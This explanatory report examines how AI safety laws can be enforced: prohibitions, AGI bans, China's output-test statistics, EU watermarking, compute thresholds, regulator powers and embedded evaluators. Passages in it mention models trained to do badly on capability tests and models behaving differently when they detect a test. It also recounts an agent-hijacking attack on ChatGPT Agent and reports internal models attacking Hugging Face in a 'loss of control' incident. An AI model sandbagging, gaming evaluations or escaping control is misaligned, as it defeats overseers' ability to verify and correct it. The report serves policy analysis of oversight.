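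Some prohibitions don't say how a breach would be detected, and how much this matters depends on the harm. The victim of a fake sexual image can complain if she finds it, but nobody outside a company can complain about a model in its data centre that can design a pathogen. By the time there are victims, it is too late. Bans on dangerous capabilities therefore need somebody to look for breaches, but only about two fifths of those in the study name any way of finding one.

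None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which the ban takes effect. Even where several jurisdictions address the same danger, their rules have little in common. For example, a developer could satisfy any one of three jurisdictions' rules on the loss of human control over AI and fail the other two. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates forbid systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for switches that can stop a system in real time, and India's guidelines require a human to approve critical actions.

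### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on common prohibitions, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The call defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

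It offers examples and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. The uses it lists include mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The behaviours it lists include AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down immediately if people lose control of them.

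Most of these examples would need much more drafting before anyone could enforce them. A chatbot that explains school chemistry arguably "facilitates" the development of chemical weapons slightly, so a treaty would have to specify how much help it prohibits. Another example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, which leaves open what counts as controlled. The example on children's safety even includes a continuing duty, since systems for children would need an impact assessment before release and constant monitoring afterwards.

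The campaign suggests three levels of enforcement. A treaty would set the rules. Governments would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations. An international body of technical experts would independently verify compliance. This proposal handles detection better than most of the laws that Schwab and colleagues studied, but it would require institutions that do not exist yet.

As evidence that states could agree, the campaign reports that six workshops in five countries all identified the same six areas of danger: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But people can agree on a list of dangers without agreeing on a rule about any of them. Schwab and colleagues compared these areas with existing law and found that only 43% of the 127 prohibitions fell within them. Only one prohibition covered chemical,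 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered cyberattacks. They conclude that national laws give negotiators little to build on where the possible harm is greatest.

Supporters can fairly reply that the lack of national bans is the reason for having a treaty, since countries that already had matching bans on AI-designed pathogens would have less need to negotiate one. A single country can also do little about a model that a company builds abroad, which may explain the lack of bans better than unwillingness does. The campaign has met diplomats from more than twenty countries, but its account of its progress includes no draft treaty, and its deadline is now weeks away.

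### Banning superintelligence

Other campaigners want to prohibit the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, or of superintelligence, which would be far more capable. Such a ban would have to apply before anyone had built the forbidden system, so its effect would depend almost entirely on how it defined that system.

The LessWrong forum post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define AGI as roughly anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a law has to take effect before the harm, but that a ban defined by extinction would take effect only when nobody was left to enforce it.

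The objection is decisive against a ban on causing extinction. It is less decisive against a ban on systems that *could* cause it, because a court could in theory apply that ban before any extinction occurred. But the government would have to prove that a particular unreleased model could end humanity, and the developer's experts would disagree. New York's early clause on "unreasonable risk" raised the same problem of proof on a smaller scale.

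The writer TsviBT had asked whether a vague definition of AGI is a problem, since courts apply vague definitions all the time. The lawyer answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, much as multinationals legally avoid most of a tax. A ban that companies avoided 80% of the time would be useless.

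The tax comparison only partly supports the lawyer's conclusion. Tax codes are among the most detailed laws, and companies often avoid tax by finding structures that the rules don't cover. A more precise ban on AGI would make breaches easier to prove, but it would also show developers exactly what remained legal.

The lawyer proposes banning measurable precursors, the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, much as nuclear treaties limit kilograms of plutonium. The post gives autonomous replication, the ability to acquire resources on a large scale, and systematic deception only as illustrations. Developers would be strictly liable, so an authority would not have to prove intent or carelessness. To show that the law can act before harm occurs, the lawyer points out that European data protection authorities can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any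 data. But "adequate security" is a general standard that companies have to meet continuously, so the example shows that a continuing duty can also take effect before harm occurs.

Lawmakers could instead define superintelligence by comparison with people, for example as AI that outperforms leading experts in almost every field. This is closer to what campaigners mean, and examiners could test for it. But they would detect a breach only after the model had been built, when its developer might already have lost control of it. To leave a margin of safety, the ban would have to begin at a lower level of ability, and lawmakers would be choosing precursors again.

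Lawmakers could also base a ban on superintelligence on intended purpose, as the EU's image ban does. A company that openly recruits researchers to build superintelligence could then break the law before it had built anything dangerous. The evidence would be its plans, job advertisements and messages to investors. Such a rule would be easy to enforce at first, but companies would soon learn to describe the same research differently. It would also miss a developer that created superintelligence while trying only to build a better coding assistant.

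Precursors go out of date, and developers can get around them. Suppose the law forbids any model that copies itself to a new server in more than 5% of test runs. A developer could stop improving the model when it reached 4%, or train it to do badly on that particular test. Even an accurate result might not last, because a user could connect the released model to better software and raise the rate to 30%. A new kind of system might also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to copying itself. The lawyer has a similar worry about computing thresholds, which policymakers may choose because they are easiest to measure.

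A precursor ban can set the limit well below the level its supporters fear, use several indicators together, and give an expert body the power to revise them. Revision brings back some of the continuing judgement that a ban was supposed to avoid. But a body that revises a threshold every year makes one public decision that applies to every developer, whereas a regulator enforcing a general duty has to examine each company's reasoning separately. Developers would also know the limit before they started training. A precursor ban would still need a test that could show whether a model had crossed the limit.

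## What a test of outputs can prove

China already tests generative AI services against a fixed pass mark, but for banned content rather than dangerous abilities. The current test is in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect in November 2025. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. SESEC, a European standards project in China, explains that the 2024 document gave companies a clear standard for the security assessment that Chinese rules on generative AI require.

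### The Chinese test

The standard lists 31 risks that a model's answers must not contain. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets; violations of other people's rights, such as defamation; and inaccurate or useless answers from services in sensitive fields, such as medicine. Many people outside China would object to a government enforcing the political items, but the same method would work with a different list.

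The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

In the test, people judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. Software also judges the answers to at least 1,000 questions, using keyword lists and classification models, which sort text into categories. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

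A model could do well on this test by refusing to answer almost anything, so the standard adds two tests of refusal. Each uses at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer includes some about China's political system, culture and history, topics that a cautious company might otherwise block entirely.

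The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard. The sizes of the question banks and the two refusal rates are in an appendix of methods "for reference", so a company could presumably defend a somewhat different procedure.

Under the 2024 document, a company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters must sign the report. The company then submits the report when it files its service with the authorities.

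Failing the test does not automatically take a service off the market. TC260 lets a company that misses a requirement explain why and either prove that it achieved the same safety another way or describe how it plans to comply. The report then records that the company "partially" met the requirements, and the authorities decide what to do.

Companies must repeat the assessment after "important" updates to a model, but neither document defines the word. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

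### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a system answers 2,000 questions without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^2000. Statisticians usually ask which values of p would make such a good result less likely than 5%, and rule those out. The highest failure rate that remains possible after n trials without a failure is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 2,000 trials this is about 0.15%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could therefore pass every trial and still produce up to 15,000 bad outputs a day. Its true failure rate might be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

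If a system completes every trial without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The same calculation applies to someone trying to get a forbidden answer. At a failure rate of 0.15%, a user making 2,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A rate that sounds low may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can automate the attempts. Protection improves if the company notices repeated attempts and blocks the account, but a test of single answers does not measure whether it does.

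### What a pass mark proves

A pass mark of 90% creates another problem, because a system's score depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. Suppose a system would answer 88% of all relevant questions acceptably, slightly too few to comply. It would pass a 100-question test about one time in three, but a 1,000-question test only about 3% of the time.

Short tests are also more likely to fail good systems. A system that answers 92% of questions acceptably would fail the 100-question test about one time in six, but the longer test about one time in a hundred.

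The table gives the chance of passing at a 90% pass mark. The last column is for a company that can take the short test up to ten times, with new questions each time, and report only its best score.

| True share of acceptable answers | Passes 100 questions | Passes 1,000 questions | Passes at least one of ten tests of 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Under 1% | Almost never | About 6% |
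| 88% | 33% | 3% | 98% |
| 90% | 58% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 92% | 82% | 99% | Over 99% |

Unlimited retries make the short test almost useless for catching a system slightly below the standard. They also weaken the longer test, since the 88% system would have about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The sampling instructions in the two Chinese documents don't limit how many times a company may repeat the test before it files its report.

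A regulator could solve this problem simply by requiring companies to report every attempt. If it pooled all 1,000 answers from ten 100-question tests, the 88% system's chance of passing would fall from 98% to 3%. This would work only if the company reported honestly or the regulator ran the tests itself.

Lawmakers also have to decide who should benefit from the remaining uncertainty. If the pass mark is 90%, a system whose true rate of acceptable answers is exactly 90% passes about half the time. If the law instead required strong evidence that the true rate was above 90%, a company would need about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000, or 96 out of 100. That would protect the public better but fail more systems that actually comply.

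### What a good score can hide

A model can fail completely on one subject and still have a high average score. Suppose a company has a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 of them about the promotion of terrorism. A model that answered all 50 badly and everything else well would score about 97.5%, well above the pass mark. It would probably also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse were about terrorism, and it answered all 20 but refused the rest, its refusal rate would still be about 96%.

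A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this but would require a larger test. Twenty answers on one risk without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of about 14% on that risk, and even 50 are consistent with a rate of nearly 6%.

The estimate of 15,000 bad outputs a day also assumes that users' requests resemble the test questions, which they may not. If only 1% of 10 million daily requests touched on the forbidden subjects, a 10% failure rate on those subjects would produce 10,000 bad outputs a day, not the million expected from applying that rate to every request. A test can also underestimate the number of bad outputs. A model might refuse a direct question about making a weapon but answer it after forty messages about a novel in which a character makes one. A test that used only single questions would miss this.

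Companies can also train a model on the questions it will face. A standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration lists such training as a way to make models safer. A company may build a bank of questions that cause risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, since developers should correct the weaknesses they find. But the standard contains no instruction to keep the training questions separate from the test questions.

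Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 98% of the questions it has practised on but only 70% of new ones. It would score 98% on a test of only old questions. If monthly updates replaced a tenth of the questions, it would still score about 95%. More than 28% of the questions would have to be new before its expected score fell below 90%. A regulator that kept its own secret set of questions would discover the problem at once.

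Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected an official test.

A test result can also become out of date when a company gives a model new tools, as xAI did with Grok, or changes its instructions, or when users discover a new way around its safeguards. A law could require a new test after every change, but large services change so often that the company would be testing almost continuously. If the law requires a new test only after "important" changes, someone has to decide which changes are important, and the company usually knows the most about them.

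### Rare catastrophes

Sampling is least useful for the harms that worry supporters of AI safety laws most. If a model gave usable instructions for a biological weapon once in every 100 million requests, a service with 10 million requests a day would give out such instructions about every ten days. A test of 2,000 random requests would have a 0.002% chance of finding even one case, and a tester would need about 300 million requests for a 95% chance.

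Instead of choosing requests at random, experts can ask directly about pathogens, disguise their purpose, and keep rephrasing until something works. This is a much better way to find a dangerous failure, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. If ten experts fail to get the instructions in two weeks, nobody can calculate the chance that an eleventh person will succeed in a year.

For such harms, a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. A single set of working instructions that other testers can reproduce proves that the safeguards are inadequate, which can justify stopping a release. Output tests can't by themselves show that a release is safe, because even a thousand refusals don't prove that the safeguards are adequate.

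The Chinese test hardly addresses these dangers. In the 2024 document, TC260 tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no questions or pass mark for any of these abilities, and none appears by name among the 31 risks.

### Checking for a mark

The EU's rule on marking AI-made content is easier to test because an inspector can use software to read a mark that the provider added on purpose. People may disagree about whether an answer is "false and harmful".

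The mark has to come with a way to find it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain that a provider does not comply if it marks its output but offers no means of detection. The marking and detection together must meet four requirements:

- **Effective:** people can use them to tell that content came from the AI system.
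- **Reliable:** they identify AI-made content accurately in normal conditions.
- **Robust:** they still work after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** they work across the systems of different companies.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this in practice. Under the code, most images, video and audio need two layers of marking. One is digitally signed metadata, information that travels with the file and is easy to read but disappears if someone takes a screenshot. The other is an invisible watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories.

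An inspector could make 200 images with the provider's tool and run them through the provider's detector. If the detector found no marks, and no exemption applied, the inspector would have strong evidence of a breach without seeing any internal documents. If it did find marks, the inspector could crop, compress and re-save the images to see whether the marks survived.

Other people can make the same check, because signatories must offer detection free of charge. Small services may charge heavy users, but regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups get unlimited free access. Users can also download a signed, timestamped result with a code that identifies the file they checked, which would be useful evidence in a complaint. If a company closes and nobody replaces its detector, it must give the detector to the authorities so they can still check old content.

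An unmarked picture found online proves much less. It could be a genuine photograph, or one that someone adjusted with AI, since the rule exempts standard editing. If an AI system generated the picture, someone could have removed the mark. The system could also have made it before August 2026, when the rule began to apply, and providers don't have to mark earlier output. The inspector can therefore prove a breach more easily by generating new images than by collecting existing ones.

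### Where judgement returns

The marking rule has no equivalent of China's 90% figure. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code sets no numerical measure of effectiveness, but providers must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories promise to test their marking before putting a system on the market. Bontcheva and colleagues let companies rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review, until recognised benchmarks exist.

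Suppose a watermark survives cropping in 97% of the company's own tests. An inspector who measures 90% would have to work out whether the company's test was too easy, and whether even 97% is enough. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, taking account of costs and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". So although the duty to mark is a specific rule, the required quality of the mark is closer to a general standard.

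The marking duty is also a continuing one, because the European Commission expects providers to keep adapting their marking and detection as the technology improves. A watermark that complies in December 2026 might not comply two years later if the provider leaves it unchanged.

False positives also matter more when AI-made content is rare. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of marked images and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If 10% of the images in a collection of 10,000 are marked, it will correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 90. If only 1% are marked, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 99, so half of its flags will be wrong. Watermarks are less reliable in text than in images, and the code allows companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts for now.

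National authorities and the AI Office can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies. But even perfect compliance would prove only that people can find out where content came from. A correctly watermarked fake recording of a politician can still deceive people who do not check for the watermark.

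### Computing power as a substitute

Nobody can test the outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet, so lawmakers who want duties to begin before or during training need something else to measure. The EU, California and New York have all chosen computing power. Crossing their thresholds brings a model or its developer under the law, but is not itself a breach.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives several reasons for this choice. Developers can estimate computing power before training, and others can measure and verify it fairly easily. Models trained with more of it also tend to be more capable. Other measures, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), have some of the same advantages but track performance less closely.

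The check is mostly multiplication. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and the chips average 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and the American threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days. An inspector could compare the developer's figure with its records of chips and training time, and perhaps with its electricity bills.

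However, a threshold measures danger only indirectly, because it uses computing power as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. The relationship between computing power and capability also changes as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every year. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, which is below the American threshold but above the EU's. By 2028 it would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below both.

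Different kinds of risk may also need different thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A single threshold low enough to cover the biological models would also cover many harmless models.

The drafters of California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, tried twice to account for changing technology. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept up with more efficient training, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before they knew whether the law applied. Legislators later replaced this test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Cost was easier to check, but *Legal Considerations for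 Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computing gets cheaper, so models well above 10^26 operations might eventually have escaped the law.

The EU's approach is more flexible. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations because of its abilities, its number of users or other criteria, and can change the threshold itself. This makes the law less likely to become outdated, but a developer just below the threshold will find it harder to predict how the law will treat its model.

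Computing power still separates the largest models from small ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two fairly large models is more capable. Training thresholds don't count the computing that models such as o1-mini do on each question, and developers now routinely rely on it. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to decide where to look first, but not to conclude that a model below it is safe.

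Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They recommend that lawmakers allow for replacing the measure as well as changing the number. That seems right for computing power, since changing the 10^26 threshold would still leave out the computing a model uses after training.

### The case for imperfect tests

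Even a short test is good at identifying very bad systems. A system that gives acceptable answers only 80% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing the 100-question test, and only about a 6% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Systems close to the pass mark are harder to judge, but a mistake about their compliance matters least if the possible harm is modest.

Such tests also take little time. A person who needs one minute to judge an answer can judge 1,000 in about 17 hours. A consumer group, a newspaper or a university could test any model that is open to the public without needing to see the company's records. They could not check whether the company had been honest in its internal risk assessment. A published pass mark also lets them compare companies and complain about the worst.

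Outside testing can help more than the company whose model is tested. Bommasani and colleagues report that methods of getting around one language model's safeguards often work on many others, so they want a way to share such findings with everyone who might need to act. They also recommend legal protection for outside researchers, who might otherwise be sued for testing a model without its developer's consent.

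Tests find only the harms somebody thought to test for, so regulators need reports from actual use to find others. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a system for reporting harmful incidents can reveal dangers that no regulator listed in advance. But companies in other fields often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it. A regulator with both test results and incident reports could still compare them. If a chatbot scored 99% on its tests while hospitals reported dozens of dangerous answers, the regulator would have reason to examine the test questions first.

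Lawmakers could also make tests much harder to game. They could have an outside body keep the questions secret, draw a large sample, count every attempt and set a minimum score for each serious risk. The tester could use an ordinary customer's account and return without warning after the model's release. Companies would still have fair notice as long as lawmakers published the forbidden content and the pass mark, just as learner drivers know what a driving test covers without knowing the route.

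These changes would help most with common, recognisable failures, such as discriminatory answers or missing watermarks, and least with a rare answer that could contribute to thousands of deaths. To assess that danger, an examiner would also have to look at how the developer searched for weaknesses, what it found and how it secured the model. That takes expertise and more access than an ordinary customer's account provides.

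## The staff, access and powers a regulator needs

The staff, access and powers a regulator needs depend mainly on where the evidence of a breach is. An inspector can detect that a watermark is missing with a laptop and an ordinary user account. To find out whether a company ignored a bad test result, the inspector needs internal records, colleagues who understand them, and legal powers to obtain the records if the company refuses to hand them over.

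| Rule | Expertise | Access | Frequency of checks | Power to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing duty to manage risk | AI researchers, security specialists, auditors | Unreleased models, test results, internal messages, staff | Continual, with more after major changes | Order safeguards; restrict or withdraw a model |
| Ban on a use | Investigators and lawyers, with some technical help | The suspect's records and the victim's evidence | After complaints, plus occasional searches | Order the user to stop; have an app removed |
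| Ban on a capability | AI researchers and specialists in the danger, such as biologists | The model with its safeguards removed | During training, before release and after upgrades | Halt training or release; secure the model |
| Ban on large training runs | Chip and data-centre engineers | Chip sales, sites, power use and computing logs | Continual for chips, repeated during large runs | Shut down the run; cut off the supply of chips |
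| Output requirement | Testers and statisticians | An ordinary account, and a detector for marks | Regular samples, and after important updates | Suspend the service until it passes |

A ban on a use is often the easiest to police, because somebody outside the company sees the result. A detective investigating a cloned voice needs the recording, the victim's statement and the suspect's account records, but does not need to know how the model works. Private uses are harder to police. If an employer secretly used a banned system to rate its staff, the only evidence might be in the employer's own files.

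A capability ban requires much deeper access, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be capable of helping, so the tester needs a version that does not refuse. The nonprofit METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw written reasoning for an evaluation before release. Ordinary customers do not get access to that version or to the raw reasoning.

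A continuing duty requires the widest mix of skills. The same official might have to assess both a biology test and the security of a data centre. The work also never ends, because a new tool or attack can make a recent assessment out of date.

### Which authorities can compel access

| Authority | Main role | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Yes, to documents, models and source code | Yes, through a Commission decision |
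| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models | No, it needs the company's consent | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models and works on standards | No, it needs the company's consent | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | Companies must file, but it cannot inspect models | No |
| California attorney general | Enforces SB 53 and other state laws | Documents, through an investigation or lawsuit | Only by asking a court |
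| New York attorney general's AI unit | Enforces the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Documents, through an investigation or lawsuit | Only by asking a court |

The AI Office has the strongest powers in the table. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how they escalate. Officials can demand documents and, if these are not enough, access to the model. They can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the Office about a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation.

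The fine for refusing access matters as much as the power to demand it. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum, 3% of turnover, for refusing access and for breaching the duty itself. Christoph gives the maximum for refusing access as 1%. If that were correct, a company with something serious to hide could save money by refusing.

The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with companies a first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This approach saves staff time and gets engineers talking, but outsiders see little of the supervision and cannot tell whether a dialogue is productive or the company is dragging it out.

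Staffing is the EU AI Office's weak point. Before the new powers began, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole. When Transformer published, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160.

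If the Office kept a team of six inside each of five frontier developers, it would need 30 of its roughly 40 safety specialists. About ten would be left to read every other company's reports, investigate incidents and prepare cases. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has also had more to do since July 2026, when it became the sole supervisor of many AI systems, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

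The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to the trade site etailment. Having its own facilities would let the Commission keep its test questions private. If officials test a model over the internet on the company's servers, the company can see the questions and train the next version on them. But testing models that can break out of test environments will require very good security engineers, whom the AI companies also want to hire.

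Britain has expertise in AI safety but lacks powers to compel developers. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes the AI Security Institute as the first state-sponsored organisation devoted to advanced AI safety. The institute tests models before and after release. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, especially on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by mid-October.

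The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers, working under such an agreement, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The testers first thought that attackers could not use the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

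Less skilled testers might have stopped at the first conclusion and reported two harmless bugs. The case is also good evidence for cooperation, because early access from OpenAI helped the CAISI team understand how the product worked. But when cooperation is voluntary, a company can choose what to show and when to stop, and the companies that refuse are likely to include some that most need testing.

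American states can compel some disclosure but have no AI inspectorate like the EU's. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, but the state must first find enough evidence to sue, and the case can take years.

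New York divides the work between two offices. A new office in the Department of Financial Services writes rules, charges fees to developers and publishes an annual report, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The attorney general created an AI unit on 17 November to lead enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will also handle chatbot safety, propose policy and give technical help to investigators across the attorney general's office. That office has encouraged employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing. Such reports can reveal internal conduct and require few resources from the regulator, but they depend on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to take the risk of reporting it.

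### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator that cannot hire enough experts can rely on experts who work for other organizations. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work at the company. The team's six members have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent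 chez Anthropic*. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their terms. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

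Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

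As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most important gap for regulators, because whether a company follows its commitments is the main legal question under California's and New York's laws. The assessors may learn a great deal about OpenAI's models without giving the attorney general any evidence of whether the company complied.

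The size of an audit team also limits what it can check. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because reading the internal documents alone would take most of their time. An earlier investigation supports his point. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

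The length of the visit also mattered. OpenAI had originally agreed to two days, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The researchers received a more complete set of records only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps, so a team that left after two days would have based its report on incomplete evidence. An authority with a legal right to the records could at least have fined the company for an incomplete answer.

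### Who pays and who edits

METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, which protects it from losing income when it criticises a developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's funders as private donors, foundations and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a charity's donors can change their minds, so a legal inspection system could not safely depend on them.

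Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture, and in this case Anthropic pays. It expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. New York's fees are one way to do this. Developers pay them, but the law sets the obligation, so no company can cut off the money after a bad report.

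Control over what evaluators can publish has changed quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports.

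The terms of 15 October allow Anthropic to require METR to remove material in narrow, agreed categories, but not to veto its conclusions. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs permission to publish.

At OpenAI, Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

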